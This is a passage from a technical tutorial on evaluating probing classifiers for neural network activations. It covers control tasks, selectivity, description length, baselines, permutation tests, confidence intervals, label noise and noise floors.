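Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't rule out every kind of memorisation. Suppose a probe has to tell nouns from verbs, and the test sentences mostly reuse words from the training sentences. If the probe can identify each word from the activations, it can memorise whether that word is a noun or a verb. It will then do well on new sentences even if the network doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

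Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe could memorise like this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train a probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
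2. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with common tags drawn more often.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in training and held-out sentences alike, regardless of context. "Table" might become a preposition everywhere.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags and measure its held-out accuracy.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

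A probe's control-task selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which each word is given a random tag. The network cannot have learned these tags in advance. The probe can still learn them, because each word always has the same tag, but only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It has to guess for words that were not in its training data.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
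|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes with a hidden layer can draw curved boundaries. With 1,000 hidden units, such a probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 20 points higher on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some numbers during training and was the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't help. The linear probe was much more selective than the 1,000-unit probe, but it still got 71% of the random tags right, so linear probes can also memorise a great deal.

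The control shows only that the probe trained on the real tags could have memorised words. The probe may have reached its score without memorising them, so the 71% is not the share of that score that is due to memorisation.

Selectivity can change how we interpret a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may mean that it represents parts of speech better, or only that it makes words easier to identify. Hewitt notes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the result reopens the question without confirming the second explanation.

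### Choosing what to randomise

Many papers use the term "control task" more loosely. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning words. The difference matters because, if each example gets its own random label, nothing the probe learns in training can help on held-out examples. Accuracy on them then falls to chance on average, however easily the probe memorises.

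Abdelwahab and colleagues ran this looser control on their concept probes, and accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer. They took this as evidence that the probes were not learning the concepts on their own. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that only counted words would also have fallen to 50%. The result does show that the scoring alone doesn't produce high accuracy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, ran a similar check on probes that predict which of ten classes a generated image will belong to, using the generator's starting noise and later stages of generation. With shuffled labels, the probes were right 10.03% of the time.

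A test for memorising has to give each item the probe might memorise one random label. Hewitt and Liang did this for each word. In Bersia and Gaintseva's study of secret words, the items would be the fine-tuned models. One could assign the secret words to the 20 models at random, keep the original split and retrain the probe. If accuracy were still near 98%, the probe must have been recognising individual models.

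*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for a probe that predicts whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The "origin control" gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the position. The "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. A probe could beat the origin control while predicting only these success rates, so a selectivity figure means little unless the control is reported with it.

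Selectivity can be negative or greater than 1. Wang and colleagues used it to follow 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. For two concepts about a word's place in the grammar of its sentence, selectivity stayed below zero, presumably because memorising one label per word was easier than the real task. It exceeded 1 for some numerical concepts, such as how probable a word is after the previous one. They scored the numerical concepts with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the mean. An R² of 0.7 on the real task and −0.5 on the control would give a selectivity of 1.2, so selectivity isn't the proportion of a concept that can be decoded.

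A more serious problem is that the control score, which is meant to measure the probe, also depends on the network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and trained logistic probes on GPT-2 to predict the tags. The probes got 48.8% of the random tags right on the trained model but only 35.8% on a copy with random weights. A network that makes words easy to identify raises the control score and so lowers selectivity, even if it represents grammar well.

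Selectivity and the untrained-network test rank the logistic probe and Li and colleagues' method, which trains a prompt and has GPT-2 produce the tag, in opposite orders. The prompt method did worse on selectivity, with 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the logistic probe. But on the untrained network it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the logistic probe got 38.8%. By that measure, the prompt learned much less on its own.

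Another option is to keep the real labels and degrade the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) calls this a control function. One example replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. Zhu and Rudzicz proved in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent if scored by cross-entropy, which penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability. Both then estimate how much information the activations carry about the labels, and the error depends on how well the probe fits the real task and the control.

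In their experiments, Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by each criterion and found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly. A more natural reading is that the choice of control and score has a large effect on which probe looks best.

Controls catch real mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read an object's colour from six language models. Probes with a hidden layer ranked the right colour in their top ten answers at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours, so a probe that had learned only which words are colours could do as well. The control probes matched or beat the real ones on all six models.

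### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes make the message much longer.

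Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With K classes and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

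Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and sends them in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. For an easy concept, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples and 0.95 after 400. Sending the labels then takes 100 + 300 × 0.152 + 600 × 0.074, or about 190 bits. For labels that the probe has to memorise word by word, the probability might be only 0.6 after 100 examples but still reach 0.95 after 400. Sending these labels takes about 365 bits, because the second probe needs more data to become as good as the first.

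Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the tags without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
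| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which makes its selectivity negative, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also ranked the layers more reliably. The probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second with one random seed and less accurate with another, while the code lengths for the two layers stayed clearly apart.

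They also got similar results with a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. On the model's first layer, the probe for the real tags shrank during training to 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Description length is a better measure than accuracy when many probes score close to 100%. It still depends on the kind of probe and its training, and the total grows with the number of examples, so lengths are comparable only on the same dataset. These experiments had about 950,000 labelled words. With a thousand examples, the early blocks would be tiny and the result probably much noisier. The length will also be short if a few telltale words give the concept away, so a short length doesn't show why the labels are easy to predict.

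### Baselines for surface wording

A probing study should compare its probe's score with several others. Each comparison can rule out a different explanation for that score if the real probe does clearly better.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe, refitted on shuffled labels many times | Luck, including luck in choosing among many probes | Anything truly correlated with the labels, even a single word |
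| Bag-of-words classifier on the text | The words give the answer, whatever their order | Phrases or word order give it without any deeper processing |
| Same probe on the embedding layer | The concept was separable before any layer ran | The layers would mix the words usefully even without training |
| Same probe on an untrained network | The network's design is enough, without training | Training taught the network something correlated with the concept |
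| Test set with no concept words from the training set | The probe memorised particular words | The new words have embeddings similar to the old ones |

A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text, ignoring their order. A probe on averaged token embeddings does almost the same thing, because its score is the average of the scores for each token. On Abdelwahab and colleagues' short ambition texts, this probe came within about four points of the last-token probe at layer 15. The embedding of the last token alone gives chance performance, so using it as the baseline would have meant attributing 41 points to the network.

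The word-based baseline should be as strong as possible. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on its test questions, requires the baseline to be the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) shows why testing a probe on new words isn't enough to rule out surface wording. Leung put positive and negative adjectives into fixed templates and trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, averaged over the tokens. None of the sentiment words in the 48 test prompts had occurred in the 144 training prompts. The probe was still 100% accurate at the embedding layer, before any later layer had processed the text. A probe can classify a new word such as "glorious" because its embedding is close to that of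 a familiar word such as "wonderful".

Leung then changed the task so that no single word determined the label. Half the prompts negated the adjective, and the label was the sentiment of the whole phrase. No linear bag-of-words classifier can solve this, because it would need a negative weight for "not" to label "wonderful" positive and "not wonderful" negative, but a positive weight to label "terrible" negative and "not terrible" positive. The probe scored exactly 50% at the embedding layer, 73% at layer 4, 88% at layer 5 and 100% from layer 8 onward.

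This is much better evidence that the network's layers contribute something, but it comes from one small model and 64 test prompts. With so few prompts, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of around 95%, and the drop from 64% to 56% between layers 2 and 3 could easily be noise. Leung also warns that the curve shows where a linear probe can read the combined sentiment, which may not be where the model computes it.

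The embedding baseline doesn't show whether the improvement in later layers required training. Even with random weights, a network mixes information from neighbouring words, and a probe can use the mixture. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but ran them through an untrained network. A linear probe on this network got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. With a hidden layer in the probe, the untrained network was slightly ahead, at 97.1% against 97.0%. These accuracies alone suggest that training added no part-of-speech information to ELMo's second layer, but the probes on that layer were far more selective, so they probably relied less on identifying words. With linear probes, selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network.

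Description length separates trained and untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, Voita and Titov's probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings. Encoding the tags took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one.

Randomising only the layers above the trained embeddings tests what those layers learned, while randomising every weight tests the effect of all the training. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and their logistic probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The drop was much larger than for ELMo, partly because they randomised the embeddings too, though the models and data also differed.

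### Picking the best layer by chance

Picking the best of many layers inflates a probe's accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no concept is unrelated to the activations, and a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers on 200 balanced examples. If the layers' scores are independent, the best will average about 57%, compared with 50% for a single layer. A score of 58% or more would come up by chance 1.4% of the time at a layer chosen in advance, but 37% of the time at the best of 32.

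Layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower than 37%, and no simple formula gives it. A permutation test measures it directly:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the best layer's score.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Refit the probes at all 32 layers, pick the best one by the same rule, and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
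5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If 240 of the 999 shuffles reached 58%, p would be 241/1,000, or 0.24, and the result would be unremarkable. The common mistake is to find the best layer with the real labels and then run the shuffles only at that layer, so that only the real score benefits from the search. Each shuffle should repeat the layer search and every other choice that depended on the labels, such as the token position or penalty strength. If the researcher chose the layer on development data and scored it once on the test set, each shuffle should repeat both steps.

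*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports selectivity and reuses the real probe's regularization penalty for the control probe. This is reasonable for measuring selectivity because it constrains both probes equally, but in a permutation test the penalty should be selected separately for each shuffle.

The shuffle also has to match how the data were produced. With matched pairs, one should swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that each pair keeps one positive and one negative. When each source has several examples but only one label, as in Bersia and Gaintseva's study, one should swap labels between whole sources. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this principle to networks that track a changing quantity through a sequence, moving each sequence's entire series of labels to another sequence.

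One shuffle of the labels isn't enough to estimate chance accuracy. Leung reports that the simple sentiment probe's selectivity (its accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels) peaked at 0.73. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the control must have scored 27% or less at that layer, far below the expected 50%. A likely reason is that positive and negative adjectives are so well separated that a shuffled probe still tends to split them cleanly, and this one happened to give most of them the wrong label. Another shuffle might have scored 70%, which would have cut the selectivity to 0.30 or less without any change in the real probe.

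Both the average and the spread of the shuffled scores therefore matter. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with two controls, random labels and random directions. The two controls differ more in spread than in average, so the paper divides each comparison by that control's spread. *Refit the Probe* uses ten shuffles across three copies of each network. This is enough to show that the control scores stay close to their expected values (between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where chance is 50%), but the smallest p-value that ten shuffles can give is 1/11, or about 0.09.

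## Measuring the classifier's own error and variation

Researchers can find out how far a probe's reading, such as a true-positive rate of 80%, might be from the truth by testing the probe on a calibration set before relying on it. A calibration set consists of labelled examples that resemble the data the probe will later measure and that played no part in fitting the probe or in choosing its layer, penalty or threshold. Shuffled labels can't replace this test, because they show only how high a probe scores when there is nothing to detect.

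Four things can make the calibration results misleading, and each needs its own check.

| Source of error | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| The test set is finite | Binomial interval, or resampling of whole groups of related examples |
| Another training sample or seed would give another probe | Refit on resampled training data and score each fit |
| Some labels are wrong | Have an independent labeller check a random sample |
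| Error rates differ between the calibration data and the data measured | Label a sample of the data measured |

### Finite test sets

If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, that is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and just under 1 point with 1,000. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value.

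That interval is too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many test sets with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. If a classifier gets every example right, the interval has zero width, which would mean complete certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For a measured accuracy p̂, and with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

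[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For Leung's probe, which got all 64 test prompts right, this gives 94% to 100%.

True-positive and false-positive rates need separate intervals, because each depends on only part of the data. The horse probe from the first section flagged 80 of 100 horse texts and 90 of 900 others. The intervals are 71% to 87% for the true-positive rate and 8% to 12% for the false-positive rate. Only 100 of the 1,000 test texts help to estimate the true-positive rate.

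These formulas also assume that the examples are independent. Suppose 20 templates each produce ten test texts, and errors on texts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 texts then provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. Resampling whole templates accounts for this correlation, although with only 20 templates the interval will be rough.

Before-and-after comparisons are more precise if both measurements use the same test examples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a benchmark with 164 programming questions. For two models with accuracies near 50%, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant if only their overall scores are compared, and about 8 points if they are compared question by question. Averaging several answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

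The gain can be large for a probe too. Suppose a probe is about 90% accurate on 1,000 texts, and after an edit 40 of its verdicts go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 2 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of ±2.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Using only the 60 changed verdicts gives ±1.5 points, so the fall probably isn't due to chance.

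### Refitting on new samples and seeds

A binomial interval describes one particular probe. It leaves out the variation between training samples, which was large at some layers in Yen's tests.

Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies between fits for probes that predict what an image generator will draw. They fitted each probe three times, changing the training subset and random seed but keeping the test set fixed. The typical standard deviation was 0.75 accuracy points on one image dataset and 0.78 on another. The largest across 945 combinations of conditions was 3.5 points. With only three fits each, some of the large values are probably due to chance, but a researcher who fitted one probe per condition could not have spotted them.

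Changing the seed alone is a weak test for a linear probe. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so fits that converge on the same data should agree whatever the seed. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), refitting linear probes with six to ten seeds, which changed the starting weights and the held-out split, moved the probe score by at most 0.0007. Retraining the underlying models gave standard deviations of up to 0.004. To see how much the probe depends on its examples, one has to resample the examples, again in whole groups if they are related. (The variance of a concept direction falls roughly as one over the number of examples.)

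Picking the best of many trained probes adds variation to the test score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Another 100 seeds would have produced a different winner with a different test score, and the probes' error bars reflect this. The error bars on the language models in the same chart reflect only the finite test set, so the two kinds of error bar don't measure the same variation.

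A significance test that doesn't refit the probe can produce too many false positives. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun simulated data with nothing to detect and tried two tests at a nominal 5% level. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, depending on the settings. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0% to 2.5% of runs.

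If a researcher uses the same frozen probe before and after an edit, the difference between its results contains no noise from refitting. But a probe trained on another sample might give a larger or smaller difference.

### Wrong labels

Test labels contain mistakes, and these change the score even if the probe is perfect. Suppose a probe agrees with the truth with probability a, and each label is wrong with probability η, whether or not the probe is right about that example. With two classes, the probe matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − η), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)η. The observed accuracy is the sum:

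a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = a(1 − 2η) + η.

If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 0.95 and a probe with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.86. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9 because a label error rate of η multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2η. A probe at chance still scores 0.5. The true accuracy is (observed accuracy − η)/(1 − 2η), which gives 0.90 for the probe that scored 0.86.

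The formula fails when the probe and the labels tend to be wrong about the same examples. If c is the share of examples on which both are wrong, the observed accuracy is a − η + 2c, whatever the pattern of errors. For a = 0.90 and η = 0.05, independent errors give c = 0.005 and an observed accuracy of 0.86. If the two are never wrong together, the observed accuracy is 0.85. If the probe repeats all the labeller's mistakes, c is 0.05 and the observed accuracy is 0.95. Systematic label errors can therefore make a probe look better than it is. This is a real risk when the same labeller supplied the training labels, since the probe may have learned the mistakes.

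An observed accuracy above 1 − η, the most that a perfect probe could get, is a warning sign that the probe may have copied labelling mistakes. The ambition dataset of Abdelwahab and colleagues is a possible case. A language model wrote the labels, which matched human labels more than 90% of the time, and a probe reached 92%. If 10% of the labels had been wrong at random, a perfect probe would have averaged 90%. But the true error rate may well have been lower, particularly after they discarded pairs with matching labels, so the score doesn't show that the probe copied mistakes. Checking a sample of the final test labels by hand would help settle whether it did.

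Label errors do more harm when a concept is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 medical scans, with a language model's reading of the radiology reports as the reference standard. If 1,000 patients have the disease, and the language model labels all of them correctly but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased, there are 1,900 positive labels. A perfect diagnostic model flags only the 1,000 real cases, so its apparent true-positive rate is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. With 5% of healthy patients mislabelled, it would be 69%. At 90% prevalence the problem reverses, and cases the language model misses lower the apparent specificity, the share of healthy patients that the diagnostic model clears.

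### Random and systematic errors in labels written by language models

Wrong labels in the training data have a different effect, because a fitting procedure can average out errors that have no pattern. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this with Laya, a classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Fitting Laya retrains its whole network, unlike fitting a linear probe. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri then corrupted some of the training labels and left the 1,065 test labels unchanged.

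| Training labels changed | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each to the most easily confused option | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

At the same 20% rate, systematic errors harm the classifier more than twice as much as random ones. When login questions are all mislabeled as password questions, the errors are consistent, and the classifier learns them as a rule. Khan and Misri did only one training run for each noisy condition. They also chose the confusable options using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. They didn't test replacing each label with one fixed but arbitrary option, so the harm might come from the consistency of the errors, the similarity of the two options, or both.

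A simpler classifier based on short sequences of words and characters lost 6.9 points with the 20% random errors and 10.1 with the systematic ones, so tolerance for bad labels depends on the classifier. Bad labels also distorted Laya's confidence scores. Average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy for the models trained on clean labels, but 24 points below accuracy with 40% random errors. A threshold set on these distorted scores would behave quite differently from one set on clean data.

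Average accuracy can hide large errors on some concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that identify a bird by first predicting 112 attributes, such as the colour of its back. When they randomly flipped 20% of the attribute labels in training, average accuracy on the attributes fell from 96.5% to 91.6%. But about 23% of the attributes fell to 66% on average, while the rest were at 99%. The noise was uniform, so a single noise rate for a dataset is a poor guide to how well a classifier will detect any one concept.

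To estimate how many labels a language model gets wrong, Khan and Misri had a model from another family relabel the test items. The two models disagreed on 3.5% of them. If both made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong on about 1.8% of items. The real rate could be higher, because this comparison misses errors that the models share. The errors may also not be random. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with unordered options, the second model chose the same option that the systematic corruption would have used, though some of these matches would occur by chance because some questions had only three options. A human check of a random sample, including items on which the models agree, would catch some of the shared errors.

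### Error rates that change between calibration and use

Even a large, perfectly labelled calibration set can give the wrong error rates if it differs from the data the classifier will be used on. Khan and Misri drew their test items from the same generator as their training data, and they warn that their accuracies may not carry over to real messages. Differences as small as typing errors can be enough. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how they break probes that read a single token. A typo sharply rotates the activation at that token, and the disturbance fades within a handful of later tokens. A probe calibrated on clean text would have a higher error rate on real user messages, more than 40% of which contain typographical or grammatical errors, according to earlier research cited in the paper. Reading the activation a few tokens later fixes much of the problem.

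Refitting a probe also changes its results more on unfamiliar data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models, but around 0.20 for some probes tested on a different dataset. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one kind of probe had a standard deviation of 0.10 across five seeds when tested on a different task, and averaging over three datasets halved it. Two probes that agree on the calibration data can rely on different cues, and they disagree only on data where those cues no longer predict the same label.

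The most direct check is to label some of the data to be measured. For an edited image generator, this means labeling a random sample of its pictures and estimating both of the classifier's error rates again. An edit that makes churches look stranger without removing them could lower the classifier's true-positive rate, which would make the concept seem more damaged than a person would judge it to be. The samples can't be tiny, because even with 200 real positives from each of the original and edited generators and a true-positive rate near 80%, the difference between the two true-positive rates has a margin of error of about 8 points. The error rates can also be used to correct a measured concept rate, but only if they hold for the data being measured.

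### The no-change run

A no-change run repeats the whole measurement with nothing altered and analyses the result as if there had been an edit. It can capture sources of error that nobody thought of, which adding up the known sources would miss. In a study of damage to an image generator, for instance, one would generate a second set of pictures from the unedited model with new seeds, classify them, and compute the drop in score from the first set. Repeating this gives a spread of drops caused only by the procedure, and this spread is the noise floor. With 19 no-change runs, an edit that has no effect would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing a bigger drop than all of them.

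Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran this check late. They were training language models to reason in Greek, and had spent weeks comparing recipes by their accuracy on Greek questions and built five new training datasets to improve it. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. They compare this to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or recipe that they had been interpreting.

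The three scores have a standard deviation σ of 4.4 points. A difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 6.2 points, so it would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate how many runs per recipe would give a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)².

By this calculation, their largest effect, 6.3 points, requires about 11 runs, and an effect of 3.2 points requires about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points, though the upper end is hardly plausible here.

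A no-change run has to vary everything that would vary in the real comparison. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of seed, those that control a model's training and those that control which answers a finished model generates. The amounts of variation they produce differ by a factor of roughly 50. An error bar from repeated sampling of one finished model is therefore almost no evidence of whether a training method works. Similarly, as Wang points out, repeated runs on the same questions don't measure how the score would change with other questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by estimating the variation between training runs separately and adding it to the interval from resampled test items.

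Researchers should measure the noise floor with the same metric as the result, because some metrics hide instability. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained probes on three language models and ran the models again with only the batch size or numerical precision changed. These settings affect how the computer rounds its arithmetic and should be irrelevant to the result. The change flipped 0.076% of verdicts for probes that read the last token of the prompt and 2.8% for probes that read the 20th generated token. In the second case, accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average, because the verdicts that became wrong were nearly offset by those that became right.

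Most of these flips happened because the rounding changed the generated text. In texts where the two runs produced different tokens, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched. To measure how an edit affects a probe's verdicts on generated text, a researcher could give the original and edited models the same fixed text, which would remove most of this noise. Khatri trained each probe once, so these figures don't include variation from refitting the probes.

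Khan and Misri's results show why it is useful to measure how often individual verdicts change through retraining alone. Four copies of Laya trained on clean labels had accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 9.5% of the test items. Retraining alone could therefore account for the 8.1% of answers that changed with 10% random label errors, but not for all of the 13.9% that changed with systematic errors.

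### When a correction adds more noise than it removes

Researchers often subtract a baseline to remove a known bias. The baseline is also an estimate, and if its error is independent of the original measurement's error, the two variances add. Braun's study shows how this can make noise look like a real effect.

Braun wanted to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. The method fits a probe at every layer to separate the benchmark questions from reference questions that the model shouldn't have seen. Memorisation should make the two sets easier to separate in later layers than at the embedding. The test statistic is therefore a weighted sum of the probes' accuracies, with weights that add up to zero, so that a gain in accuracy that is equal at every layer cancels out.

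The two sets may also differ in wording, and a probe's ability to detect wording can change with depth even if the model has memorised nothing. In one simulation, where surface differences became 50% easier to detect by the last layer, the test gave false positives 72% of the time. To correct for this, Braun used a placebo comparison. He searched for a way to split the reference questions alone into two groups that differed in some surface feature and were about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the original two sets. The model should have seen neither group, so any change with depth had to come from the wording. Subtracting this baseline reduced the false positive rate to 5% in the same simulation.

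The real test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had planted a random subset of the PIQA benchmark in its training data. One version contained 7 copies of each planted question, and another 50. Because these questions were chosen at random, their wording shouldn't differ systematically from that of the questions left out. Braun ran the probes on the full records and on the questions alone.

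| Copies in training | Text the probe read | Corrected statistic | p, baseline treated as exact | Spread of baseline ÷ spread of null | p, baseline's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

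There were three reasons to doubt the one result that looked like a detection, which had p = 0.0075, or 0.03 after multiplying by four to allow for the four tests. The trace was apparently clearer from 7 copies than from 50. The statistic for the same questions changed sign when the probe was given less of each record. The result also wasn't significant without the baseline correction.

The permutation test shuffled the labels and refitted the probes but used the same baseline every time. Braun recalculated the baseline with eight random splits and found that its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. When he added random noise of that size to each shuffled result, p rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. With a ratio of 1.31, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times the original. A p-value of 0.0075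 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations, and dividing that by 1.65 gives 1.47, or p = 0.07.

The simulations had missed the problem because they split the reference questions by a feature closely tied to the simulated differences in wording. With real text, researchers have to guess which feature matters, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary. When Braun made the feature less informative in simulation, the baseline's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

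Braun kept the correction because the uncorrected test can fail badly, but now requires every result to be reported with the ratio of the two spreads. Eight splits give only a rough estimate of that ratio. If the baseline is normally distributed, its true standard deviation could be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. Even at the low end, the baseline would be nearly as variable as the null. The adjusted p-value also assumes that the baseline's errors are independent of the rest, although both use some of the same reference questions. Averaging the baseline over many splits would reduce the noise from the choice of split, but not the noise from having a limited number of reference questions.

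## How classifier errors limit the damage that can be measured

Suppose someone edits an image generator to stop it drawing horses and wants to check that it can still draw donkeys. They prompt it for donkeys before and after the edit, and use a classifier to estimate how many of the pictures show one. The estimate usually differs from the true share, by an amount that depends on the classifier's false positive and false negative rates.

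### The floor, the ceiling and the slope

Let θ be the share of pictures that show the concept, t the classifier's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The classifier reports the concept in two situations. Either the picture shows it and the classifier catches it, which happens with probability tθ, or the picture doesn't show it and the classifier raises a false alarm, which happens with probability f(1 − θ). The observed rate p is the sum:

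p = tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ.

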